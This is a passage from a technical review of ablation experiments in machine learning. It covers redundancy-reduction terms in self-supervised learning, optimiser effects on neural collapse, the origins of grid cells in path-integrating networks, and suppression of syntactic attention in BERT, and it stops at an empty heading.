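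To test whether the kind of redundancy matters, Zollikofer and colleagues replaced the redundancy term with an adversary. The adversary hides about half the units in the projector output and predicts them from the rest, and training penalises the encoder and projector when those predictions are accurate. They also trained Barlow Twins with $\lambda = 0$. The datasets in this table are smaller than ImageNet, and each result is the average of three seeds.

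| Redundancy term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise (Barlow Twins) | 92.2% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| Linear adversary | 92.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Nonlinear adversary, three layers | 86.7% | 47.7% | 64.3% |
| None | 77.7% | 34.1% | 50.8% |

Removing the term lowers performance by 14 to 37 points, depending on the dataset. The linear adversary works about as well as the pairwise term, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on penalising correlations exactly as Barlow Twins does.

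When Zollikofer and colleagues gave the adversary more than one layer, accuracy was lower, but training also removed less redundancy by all three measures. The penalty therefore failed its manipulation check, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that nonlinear redundancy is harmless or useful. They appropriately conclude only that they found no evidence that reducing nonlinear redundancy helps.

They also conclude that high-performing methods reduce redundancy implicitly, because the methods that outperformed the one with the linear adversary (BYOL, Barlow Twins, VICReg and the contrastive method NNCLR) all had less redundant encoder outputs. Barlow Twins and VICReg have explicit terms against redundancy, so only BYOL and NNCLR are evidence for an implicit effect. NNCLR beat the linear adversary on only one dataset, by 0.05 points, well within the variation between seeds. Across all methods,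 redundancy and accuracy were clearly related on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The comparison by Bardes and colleagues is better evidence that methods without a redundancy term can reduce redundancy, but it is unclear how much this explains their accuracy.

### When removing a decorrelation term changes nothing

If removing a covariance term leaves redundancy in the encoder output unchanged, the experiments above suggest other explanations to rule out before concluding that the term did nothing or that the task itself produces decorrelated units.

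Removing a loss term may have little effect because another component has taken over its role. For example, when SimSiam is combined with VICReg's loss terms, removing the covariance term looks harmless as long as the predictor is present. The researcher can test for this by removing the term both with and without the predictor. The researcher can also vary batch normalisation in the projector, the stop-gradient and the moving average, since each can change what a loss term needs to do.

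The change may have happened in a layer the researcher didn't measure. A covariance term acts on the projector output and affects the encoder only indirectly. VICReg's accuracy rises from 55.9% to 68.6% when the projector output grows from 256 to 8,192 dimensions, while the encoder output stays at 2,048. Bardes and colleagues argue that decorrelating many nonlinear functions of the encoder output also reduces dependence among that output's dimensions, not just correlation. Zollikofer and colleagues found that deeper projectors left less linear and nonlinear redundancy in the encoder output, and that a larger $\lambda$ doesn't always reduce it. Measuring both outputs would show whether the term affected the projector, the encoder or neither.

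The redundancy measure may also be too narrow. As the projector got deeper, linear and nonlinear redundancy in the encoder fell, while pairwise redundancy showed no clear trend. A study that used only pairwise correlations would therefore have reported a null result. A null result is much stronger evidence about the network if all three measures stay the same in both outputs and the term's gradient was large enough to matter.

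The opposite result, in which redundancy rises but accuracy doesn't fall, is easier to interpret. It suggests that accuracy on this classification test doesn't depend on the lower redundancy, though higher redundancy might still reduce performance on other tasks.

### LeJEPA and its successors

Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace the collection of safeguards with a single loss term that specifies the whole distribution of outputs. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) propose that outputs should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, whose dimensions are independent of one another. In principle, this rules out complete collapse, dimensional collapse and all redundancy, including nonlinear redundancy.

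The SIGReg term projects the outputs for a batch onto many random directions and measures how far the distribution of the projected values in each direction is from a standard Gaussian. With enough directions, a similar term that checked only the mean and standard deviation in each direction would recover VICReg. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the distance between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg.

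Adding SIGReg to the loss let Balestriero and LeCun remove the safeguards against collapse that BYOL and SimSiam depend on. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with and without a predictor, and with and without a teacher network made by averaging weights. With a three-layer projector, the four versions scored between 82.8% and 83.9%, and the version with neither did best. On a small vision transformer without a predictor, the teacher raised accuracy by 3 points, so a teacher can still be useful even when it isn't needed to prevent collapse.

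The experiments provide less evidence about SIGReg itself. With eight views per image, accuracy was 76.7% at $\lambda = 0.001$, 84.3% at 0.05 and 77.7% at 0.5. This sweep shows how sensitive the method is to the strength of the term, but it doesn't include zero. The result at 0.001 shouldn't be extrapolated to zero, because even that small coefficient excludes constant outputs from the minima, whereas at zero, with no predictor or teacher, constant outputs minimise the remaining loss.

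*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added SIGReg to I-JEPA, which already had two safeguards against collapse, a predictor and a moving-average teacher. The SIGReg penalty fell from 0.033 at the start of training to 0.0011 at the end, and the effective rank of the outputs was 186, compared with 107 without SIGReg. The original safeguards had prevented complete collapse but left many dimensions nearly unused. The rise in effective rank is a better manipulation check than the fall in the penalty.

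Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that a low SIGReg penalty does not prove that outputs are isotropic Gaussian. They took batches of 256 outputs with 64 dimensions each, confined them to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All the batches passed as isotropic Gaussian, with lower penalties than any of 1,000 batches drawn from a real isotropic Gaussian. Of the batches confined to 32 dimensions, 90% passed.

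The reason is sampling noise. If outputs fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, but with the right total variance, then the variance they show along a random direction is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Across directions, it varies by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

which is 0.010 for $d = 64$ and $r = 48$. But even for a perfect Gaussian, a variance estimated from $n$ outputs varies by about $2/n$, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. The two are too close to distinguish reliably. Projecting onto more directions doesn't help, because neither quantity depends on the number of directions. A batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and SIGReg then detects the missing dimensions. In actual LeJEPA training, Das and Chaudhari found that the outputs had far fewer effective dimensions than an isotropic Gaussian would.

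They then ran a removal test on the Gaussian target itself. A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when the lengths of its vectors follow a particular distribution, their directions are uniform, and length and direction are independent. Das and Chaudhari wrote a separate loss term for each condition and removed the one for independence. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet-100 with three seeds per version:

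| Loss term added to similarity between views | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction | 81.0% | 114.7 |

Removing the independence term increased dependence sixfold, so the term had been active, and accuracy rose by one point. A second measure of dependence would make the check stronger, since this one is a rescaled version of the quantity the term minimises. The comparison also covers only one strength of the term, and a weaker one might not reduce accuracy.

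A calculation had already shown that removing the independence term can't cause dimensional collapse as long as the other two terms give the lengths and directions the right distributions. The outputs then vary almost equally in every direction, whether or not length and direction are independent. With 256 dimensions, the average squared output along any direction is between 0.875 and 1.125, compared with exactly 1 for the Gaussian. Removing the term mainly permits dependence that correlations don't reveal.

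The similarity term explains why training produces this dependence. If all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$ and $D_i$ measures how much their directions disagree, the similarity term is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i.$$

For a fixed set of lengths, the sum is smallest when the images whose views disagree most have the shortest vectors. These tend to be ambiguous images, such as those of small or partly hidden objects. Forcing length to be independent of direction conflicts with this arrangement. In networks trained with SIGReg, ambiguous images still had shorter vectors, even though this pattern cannot occur at the minimum of the SIGReg term.

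This is better evidence about higher-order dependence than the nonlinear adversary provided, because here the property clearly changed. It covers only the dependence between length and direction, so other kinds of nonlinear redundancy could still be harmful. Das and Chaudhari built a regulariser, PolarReg, that omits the independence condition. With a large vision transformer on ImageNet, it reached 78.8% after 400 epochs, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA.

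## Tracing where a property comes from: neural collapse and grid cells

In self-supervised learning, researchers add each loss term for a stated purpose, so it is clear which terms to remove in a test. Some properties of trained networks have no obvious cause, and researchers disagree about whether they come from the task or from some detail of the training recipe. Examples include neural collapse, a symmetrical arrangement in the last layer of a classifier, and hexagonal activity patterns in networks that track their position.

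### Neural collapse

Classifiers often reach perfect accuracy on their training data long before training ends. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that the last hidden layer becomes more and more regular if training continues. They called this neural collapse. It has three main parts, each with a measure that reaches zero when collapse is complete:

- NC1: all training images of a class produce the same activations, so the class shrinks to a single point, its mean.
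- NC2: the class means form a simplex, in which they are all equally far apart. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $K$ classes, any two means, measured from their common centre, have a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$.
- NC3: the weights that the last layer uses to score a class point in the same direction as that class's mean.

Most theories of neural collapse analyse the loss and ignore the optimiser. A common simplification treats the activations of the last hidden layer as free variables that training can set directly. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that every global minimum of this model is collapsed if the loss includes an L2 penalty. They also trained real networks with SGD and Adam, and concluded that collapse occurs regardless of the optimiser.

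Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested that conclusion with about 3,900 training runs. The main grid covered two architectures, three datasets of small images, six optimisers and 108 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The analysis included only the runs that reached 99% accuracy on their training data, about 2,500 in total. The grid has one run per combination, so differences between runs reflect both the settings and chance.

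Adam and AdamW gave very different results, although they differ only in how they apply weight decay. The table shows results for a small ResNet trained for 200 epochs on pictures of clothing. "Standard" means the setup of the 2020 study, and "best" means the run with the lowest NC3.

| Optimiser | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, standard | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
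| AdamW, standard | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Adam, best | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, best | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure called NC0, which is the size of the sum of all the classes' weight vectors in the last layer. The vectors of a simplex sum to zero, so NC0 should be zero if collapse is complete. With AdamW, it grew during training.

NC3 starts near 1.41, the value for unrelated directions. Adam's 0.29 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.96 between weights and class means, and AdamW's 0.78 corresponds to 0.70. None of these measures reaches exactly zero in finite training, and there is no accepted threshold for collapse. In 2025, Harun and colleagues saw NC3 values around 0.5 and concluded that AdamW does produce collapse, but Zhao and colleagues consider such values misleading.

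Both readings have some support, because some parts of collapse can occur without the others. In AdamW's best run, the classes shrank to points (NC1) and their means approached a simplex (NC2) at least as closely as under any other optimiser in that comparison, but the last layer's weights did not align with those means. Someone who measured only NC1 and NC2 would conclude that AdamW collapses as fully as Adam.

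### Weight decay inside and outside the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss for a weight $w$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay coefficient. If $\text{opt}(\cdot)$ stands for whatever the optimiser does to a gradient before taking a step, the two kinds of weight decay are:

$$\text{coupled:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{opt}(g + \lambda w)$$

$$\text{decoupled:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{opt}(g) - \eta\lambda w$$

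Coupled weight decay is the gradient of an L2 penalty in the loss, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are identical under plain SGD, which doesn't rescale each weight's gradient. They differ between Adam, which uses coupled decay, and AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, because both optimizers divide each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. For two weights of size 1 with typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.01, a decay coefficient $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a learning rate $\eta$, AdamW shrinks both weights by $0.0005\eta$ per step. Adam divides the decay along with the gradient, so it shrinks them by about $0.005\eta$ and $0.05\eta$.

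Setting $\lambda$ to zero therefore removes a loss term under Adam but part of the update rule under AdamW, so the two experiments test different things even if both papers call them "no weight decay". Theories about the minima of a penalised loss apply to the coupled version, Adam, because training with it can settle only where $g + \lambda w = 0$, while AdamW generally settles elsewhere.

The effect on neural collapse is easiest to see in NC0. For one image, the gradient on the weight vector of class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)h$, where $h$ is the image's activations, $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across classes. Under SGD, the sum of the weight vectors is therefore a conserved quantity, like the imbalance in the two-weight network.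 The task loss can't change this sum, and only weight decay can shrink it.

With decoupled decay, SGD multiplies the sum by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. If the standard run started with a learning rate of 0.0679 and used $\lambda = 0.0005$, both values in the grid, NC0 should fall by 69%, and the measured fall was 68.9%. Coupled decay reduced NC0 by more than 99.5% because it also passes through the optimiser's momentum, which adds up successive gradients. A momentum of 0.9 makes coupled decay about ten times as strong as decoupled decay with the same coefficient. The two versions of SGD therefore differ mostly in the strength of their decay. Their best runs reached similar NC3 values, 0.13 with coupled decay and 0.10 with decoupled.

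Zhao and colleagues tried weight decay coefficients as high as 10 for AdamW, so the strength of the decay doesn't explain the gap between Adam and AdamW. They analyse sign descent, which is Adam with its averaging switched off. It uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In their model, the activations have already collapsed and only the last layer trains, starting from zero. With $K$ classes, symmetry gives each class one positive weight $a$ and $K - 1$ negative weights $-b$. The classes' weight vectors sum to zero only if $a = (K-1)b$, or $a = 9b$ with ten classes.

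The gradient on $a$ is nine times the gradient on each $-b$, so SGD would keep them in the right proportion. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so $a$ and $b$ grow equally fast. With decoupled decay, each stops growing when the decay balances the sign update, which has size 1. This happens at $a = b = 1/\lambda$, so the vectors never cancel. With coupled decay, each stops growing when the decay balances its own gradient. This makes $a$ nine times as large as $b$, as collapse requires, provided the learning rate decreases suitably to zero.

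The evidence for Adam itself is experimental. Zhao and colleagues combined both kinds of decay in one optimiser, with coefficients summing to 0.0005, and trained on handwritten digits. As the coupled share rose, NC0, NC2 and NC3 fell smoothly. Equal coefficients don't give the two kinds of decay equal strength, so stronger decay may explain part of this trend. Validation accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it doesn't depend on full collapse, though handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a difference would be hard to see. A larger network trained on ImageNet also failed to collapse fully under AdamW. Preliminary results on a small vision transformer were less clear, with NC3 lowest at intermediate strengths of decay under both optimisers.

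### How long is long enough

Zhao and colleagues also trained the small ResNet with SGD and no weight decay, for ten times as long as usual. The approximate results, beside the best SGD run with decay, were:

| Training | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 epochs with weight decay | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 epochs without | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

The comparison somewhat favours weight decay, because the run with decay is the best of a large grid. But the gap is wide, and the networks without decay had classified all their training images correctly by epoch 40. Zhao and colleagues conclude that weight decay is essential for seeing collapse in training runs of practical length.

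They also cite a theoretical result that seems to say the opposite. In 2021, Ji and colleagues showed that a simplified model collapses under gradient flow without any weight decay. But that result describes what training approaches given unlimited time, and the approach can be extremely slow. Once a network classifies an image correctly, the gradient from that image shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the correct class wins. If the margin grows at that rate, then

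$$\frac{dm}{dt} = e^{-m}, \qquad m = \ln(1 + t),$$

starting from zero. The margin is 5.3 at $t = 200$ and 7.6 at $t = 2{,}000$, and every further tenfold increase in training adds only another 2.3. The actual experiment slowed down even more, because the learning rate fell tenfold after a third of training and again after two thirds. Measured by the sum of the learning rates, 90% of the training took place in the first third.

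Without weight decay, a nonzero NC0 doesn't rule out collapse. NC0 can't change under SGD in that case, but the proof that collapse requires NC0 to vanish shows only that the sum it measures must vanish relative to the size of the weights. Without decay the weights can grow without limit, and a constant sum then becomes negligible beside them. Weight decay prevents this growth, so an NC0 that doesn't vanish is still evidence against collapse under AdamW. In the sign-descent model with ten classes, the sum stays at 80% of its largest possible value relative to the weights.

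A finite run can show a measure's value and direction during training, but finding its limit requires theory. Without weight decay, the measures were still falling slightly after 2,000 epochs, and in the theory for the simplified model they can reach zero, so this run is weak evidence about the limit. With AdamW, training for 2,000 epochs barely changed NC0 and NC3, and the theory for sign descent gives a limit above zero. Two networks that both look uncollapsed at the end of training can therefore support different conclusions about the limit.

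Similar training loss doesn't guarantee a similar degree of neural collapse either. Two SGD runs that differed only in momentum, 0.7 and 0.9, ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain involved in navigation. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells belong to modules whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. Spacing differs between modules. Disrupting these cells in mice impairs path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements.

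Several groups trained recurrent networks to perform path integration and reported that some units developed lattices. The network receives a starting position and a sequence of velocities, and updates its activity at every time step. The loss compares its outputs with targets that encode the correct position. These targets can be plain coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire around a particular place. A Gaussian place cell has a simple bump of activity. Researchers make a centre-surround place cell by subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one, which leaves a ring of negative values around the central bump.

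Each of these targets trains the network to track its position, but with a different loss. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how much the choice matters. They varied the targets, architecture, optimiser and other settings, concentrating on combinations that earlier papers had found favourable. They counted a network as tracking its position if its error was below 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 m wide, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

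Most networks learned to track their position, and few developed grids. The share that did means little because it depends on which settings the researchers included, but the pattern across training targets is more informative. Coordinates and Gaussian place cells produced no grids, and only certain centre-surround targets did. Several earlier papers described making these targets by plain subtraction of bumps, but their code normalised the bumps first. With plain subtraction of equally high bumps, the grids disappeared. They also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave the place cells several bumps of varying sizes, as real place cells have, though those networks tracked their position just as well.

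Even successful networks developed only one module, and its spacing increased with the width of the targets, so the researchers had in effect set the spacing by choosing the targets.

### The case for a general theory

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) explain why these ingredients matter in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Many such networks have to find patterns of activity across the room that a single layer of weights can turn into the targets. According to their theory, the best patterns are the waves that contribute most to the similarity between target outputs at different places.

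A one-dimensional example shows why the surround is important. Suppose the similarity between the targets at two places a distance $d$ apart is

$$s(d) = e^{-d^2/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d^2/8},$$

which is positive for neighbouring places and negative at medium distances. The strength of a wave with frequency $k$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-k^2/2} - e^{-2k^2}.$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and greatest at $k \approx 0.96$, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. Without the surround, only $e^{-k^2/2}$ remains, which is greatest at $k = 0$, meaning uniform activity.

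In two dimensions, waves of the favoured frequency are about equally useful in every direction, so accuracy alone does not determine the pattern. Sorscher and colleagues prove that a penalty on negative activity favours combinations of three waves at 120 degrees to each other, which form a hexagonal lattice. The sum of three such waves ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. When both sums are scaled to a variance of 1, the minimum is −1.22 for three waves and −2 for two, so the hexagonal pattern has less negative activity.

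Simulations with three quite different architectures matched the theory. Broad targets without a surround gave square lattices, a surround gave irregular patterns, and a surround combined with nonnegative activity gave hexagons. The networks with nonnegative activity scored higher on hexagonal symmetry at every strength of weight decay. Weight decay did help the networks keep tracking their position outside the arena where they had trained.

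The strongest form of this claim is that a network will tend to develop hexagons, whatever its architecture, if it has to produce centre-surround outputs from nonnegative activity. The nonnegativity has a clear biological basis, because neurons can't fire at negative rates. The settings need careful choice, but that isn't a serious objection, since the brain might have those settings.

The strongest counterargument is that the surround is unrelated to the task. It doesn't improve path integration, and it already determines the frequency of the lattice. One of the three architectures also develops hexagons, though it doesn't perform path integration. So path integration is neither sufficient nor necessary for hexagonal activity, even though the paper's summary presents hexagonal grids as arising in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

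### Reply and rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the 2022 criticism. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe and contest that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, Sorscher's group treated the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already covered the new results. The group also argued that grids survive changes in the width of the targets, and that even Gaussian targets can produce lattices with the right settings.

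The reply showed grids for widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had tested 8 to 20 cm. They found the same sensitivity to width when they repeated their test with networks as large as those in the reply. These results don't conflict, because grids can be robust over the narrower range and still be fragile over the wider one.

With Gaussian targets, the code released with the reply did produce lattices, but they were square. It used a more elaborate architecture with 50% dropout in one layer. Reducing the dropout, or changing the learning rate or the optimiser, removed the lattices without harming path integration. The simpler networks of the earlier papers, trained on Gaussian targets of many widths, produced nothing more grid-like than filtered noise. The lattices in the reply were therefore real, but they depended on the architecture and training settings as well as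 the targets.

The theory's predictions also held only in part. As expected, plain centre-surround targets outside the predicted range of bump heights produced no lattices. Within that range, only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the normalised version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds failed. A single success selected from so many runs is weak evidence that its settings work. The surround therefore seems necessary in these simple networks but far from sufficient.

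The successful networks may not resemble the brain, because Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than centre-surround curves do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

### Which loss terms later models need

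Another family of models replaces the surround with a loss term for conformal isometry. This term requires a small step in any direction to change the network's activity by an amount proportional to the length of the step. Removal tests on two of these models, *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018) and *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), gave the following results:

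| Model | Change to the loss | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Isometry term removed | Grids remain but are less clear, with some stripes |
| 2018 | Only the isometry term kept | No grids |
| 2018 | Only the term for closeness between places kept | No grids |
| 2022 | Isometry term removed | No hexagons |
| 2022 | Zero-step term removed | Hexagons remain, but path integration is inaccurate |

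The zero-step term requires activity to stay the same when the animal stands still. Without it, the network still developed hexagonal patterns but tracked position poorly, whereas many other networks track position well without hexagonal patterns. The isometry term seems essential in the 2022 model but only helpful in the 2018 model, so its importance depends on the rest of the model.

The isometry condition can also be built into the network instead of the loss. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) does this by rescaling the network's velocity input. Hexagonal patterns still appear, although the loss has no isometry term. If an isometry term were removed from the loss of such a network, the architecture could compensate and hide the effect.

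Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review this literature and argue that it largely agrees despite the disputes. On their account, grid cells are a precise code for position that also supports path integration, under biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Path integration explains why the grid cells in a real module share one orientation. Models without it still produce hexagonal activity, but the hexagons' orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart. Adding it gives all the units the same orientation.

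Getting several modules also depends on how the loss rewards telling places apart. Losses that Dorrell and Whittington call linear keep rewarding a network for separating places whose activity is already very different. A nonlinear loss uses a factor such as $e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the activity at two places. Raising $D$ from $\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ lowers this factor by 0.47, but raising it from $3\sigma$ to $4\sigma$ lowers it by only 0.01, so the network gains more by separating places it still confuses. When they optimised small populations of nonnegative units under each combination, the best codes were:

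| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing places | Several modules of grid cells |

Removing path integration eliminates the grids under either loss, while making the loss linear only reduces the number of grid modules. When there are more units than places to distinguish, the network produces place cells under both losses, with or without path integration, so whether either change has a visible effect depends on the number of units.

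Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several aligned modules without having them built in. One is from their own group, and Schaeffer and colleagues published the other in 2023. The 2023 model combines the same nonlinear loss for separating places with an isometry term, a term that limits total activity, and nonnegative activity of fixed overall size. For modules, then, the agreement Dorrell and Whittington describe is supported by few independent successes. The agreement is also incomplete. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped activity patterns, rather than grid cells, appear to perform the path integration, and the network does not need its grid cells. In the mechanistic models that best match brain recordings, grid cells are essential to path integration.

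### Robust within a range

Neural collapse looked universal partly because researchers had compared optimisers such as SGD and Adam, which are very different but both usually apply weight decay through the gradient. The networks in which Sorscher and colleagues found hexagons also differed widely in architecture, but all had centre-surround targets and a nonnegativity constraint. Both properties persisted through large changes to the setup but disappeared after a small one.

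More runs of the same kind would not have revealed this. A more useful approach is to list what all the successful runs have in common, including parts of the setup that don't appear in the loss, and change those things one at a time. The list would have included coupled weight decay for neural collapse and the shape of the targets for grid cells. The shape of the targets is easy to overlook because it seems to be part of the task.

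How much such a boundary matters depends on which side of it the systems of interest lie. Decoupled weight decay is now the default in many optimisers, so many networks in use may not show full neural collapse. If real place cells lack the surround, the brain also lies outside the range where the simplest path-integration networks develop hexagons, and explaining its grid cells requires something else.

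## Interpretability: syntactic attention and superposition

Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for structures that people can understand, such as a component that links each verb to its object. The network may not need a structure that is easy to understand. A few studies of language models have tested whether it does by penalising or rewarding such a structure during training.

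### Heads that follow grammar

Each attention head in a language model gives every word a set of weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much information that word takes from each word in the text. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the grammatical neighbours of "nests" are the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". Some heads in trained models put most of their weight on one kind of grammatical neighbour. For example, one head may link objects to verbs while another links nouns to adjectives. Researchers call this syntactic attention structure.

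In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT needs this structure. BERT learns by predicting masked words from the words on both sides. To measure the structure, the researchers found the attention head that best identifies each grammatical relation, then calculated the attachment score, which is how often that head's strongest link joins a word to its grammatical parent.

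In ordinary training, the attachment score jumps within a brief window, while the loss falls steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Grammatical ability starts to improve sharply soon afterwards. BLiMP, which tests that ability, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing would get 50%.

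This order of events suggests that the ability depends on the structure, but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained BERT with an added term:

$$\text{loss} = L + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left[\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{h}_{ji}\right].$$

The sum is over all pairs of words that an automatic parser identified as grammatically linked. $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the class-selectivity penalty.

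Each condition had three seeds. The table gives averages, with standard errors for BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
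| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing the structure prevents complex grammatical abilities from emerging. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the suppressed models still score 12 points above guessing, about half the usual margin. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only three seeds. The standard errors give a 90% interval of about −2 to 28 points for the 13-point gap at 300,000 steps. The increase in loss is much clearer, at 0.21 with standard errors of 0.02 or less.

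Promoting syntactic attention improved BERT's word-prediction loss early in training but made it much worse later, without a clear effect on BLiMP. More syntactic attention than BERT develops by itself therefore seems to bring little grammatical benefit.

The evidence that brief suppression helps is weak. Chen and colleagues tried several durations and picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. They then compared it with ordinary training on that same measure, where its loss was 0.02 lower. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps.

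Under suppression, the loss has its own early, sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, as the model learns to rely more on distant words. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models on every measure. After longer suppression, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

### No correlation between seeds

Chen and colleagues also examined the 25 MultiBERTs, which differ only in their seed, and found no correlation between attachment score and either loss or BLiMP. Syntactic attention could still affect grammar, since ordinary seeds may differ too little in syntactic attention for its effect to show.

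Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of attachment score adds 0.3 points to BLiMP. If the attachment score has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, it contributes only 0.3 points to the spread in BLiMP. If other causes contribute 2 points, the correlation is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.15.$$

A study of 25 seeds would detect a correlation this small only about 11% of the time. But a penalty that lowered the attachment score by 40 points would lower the BLiMP score by 12 points.

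A threshold would have the same result. If grammatical ability needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more, and every ordinary run has enough, the correlation across runs is zero even though suppression does great harm. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their models trained with promotion, BLiMP scores began to rise sharply before the attachment score had levelled off, and they suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold.

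It is also possible that syntactic attention really is irrelevant and the penalty lowered BLiMP through an off-target effect.

### Specialised heads or access to words

The penalty raises the loss when any head attends strongly from a word to its grammatical neighbours, whether or not the head specialises in a grammatical relation. These neighbours are often the most useful words for a prediction. For example, to choose between "this" and "these" before "patients", a model needs information from "patients". The suppressed models might therefore do badly because they can't easily get information from these neighbours, rather than because they lack specialised heads.

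The results rule out one version of this objection, that the suppressed models fail at grammar only because they are worse language models. The promoted models had a much higher loss than the suppressed ones but scored 15 points higher on BLiMP at 300,000 steps. The suppressed models also nearly caught up with ordinary models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks (an average of 0.73 compared with 0.74), so their lasting weakness was at least partly specific to grammar.

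The penalty also still allows some information to pass between grammatical neighbours. Because it uses the maximum over heads, one head with a weight of 0.9 on a neighbour adds 0.9 to the penalty, while weights of 0.1 in all of BERT's 144 heads add only 0.1. Information could therefore travel through many weak links, though each head would then take 90% of its input from other words. It could also travel indirectly, from one word to an unrelated word in one layer and on to the grammatical neighbour in the next. Neither the penalty nor the attachment score measures this indirect route, so some of the remaining grammatical ability may come from structure that has moved there.

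Chen and colleagues argue that their penalty is narrowly targeted, but accept that the true cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention. They also point out that grammatical ability still appeared after the structure even when they changed when the structure appeared. But lifting the penalty restores access to neighbouring words and permits specialised heads at the same time, so either change could explain this timing.

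A useful control would be a placebo penalty that applies the same formula to pairs of words that are equally far apart but not grammatically linked. If BLiMP scores fell just as much, the drop would have little to do with grammar. To test specialisation, a separate penalty would have to let heads attend to grammatical neighbours but discourage any head from favouring one relation over the others. Without such controls, the experiments support the claim that BERT needs strong direct attention between grammatically linked words to learn grammar well, but they give much less support to the claim that it needs a specialised head for each relation.

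### Induction heads and human reading

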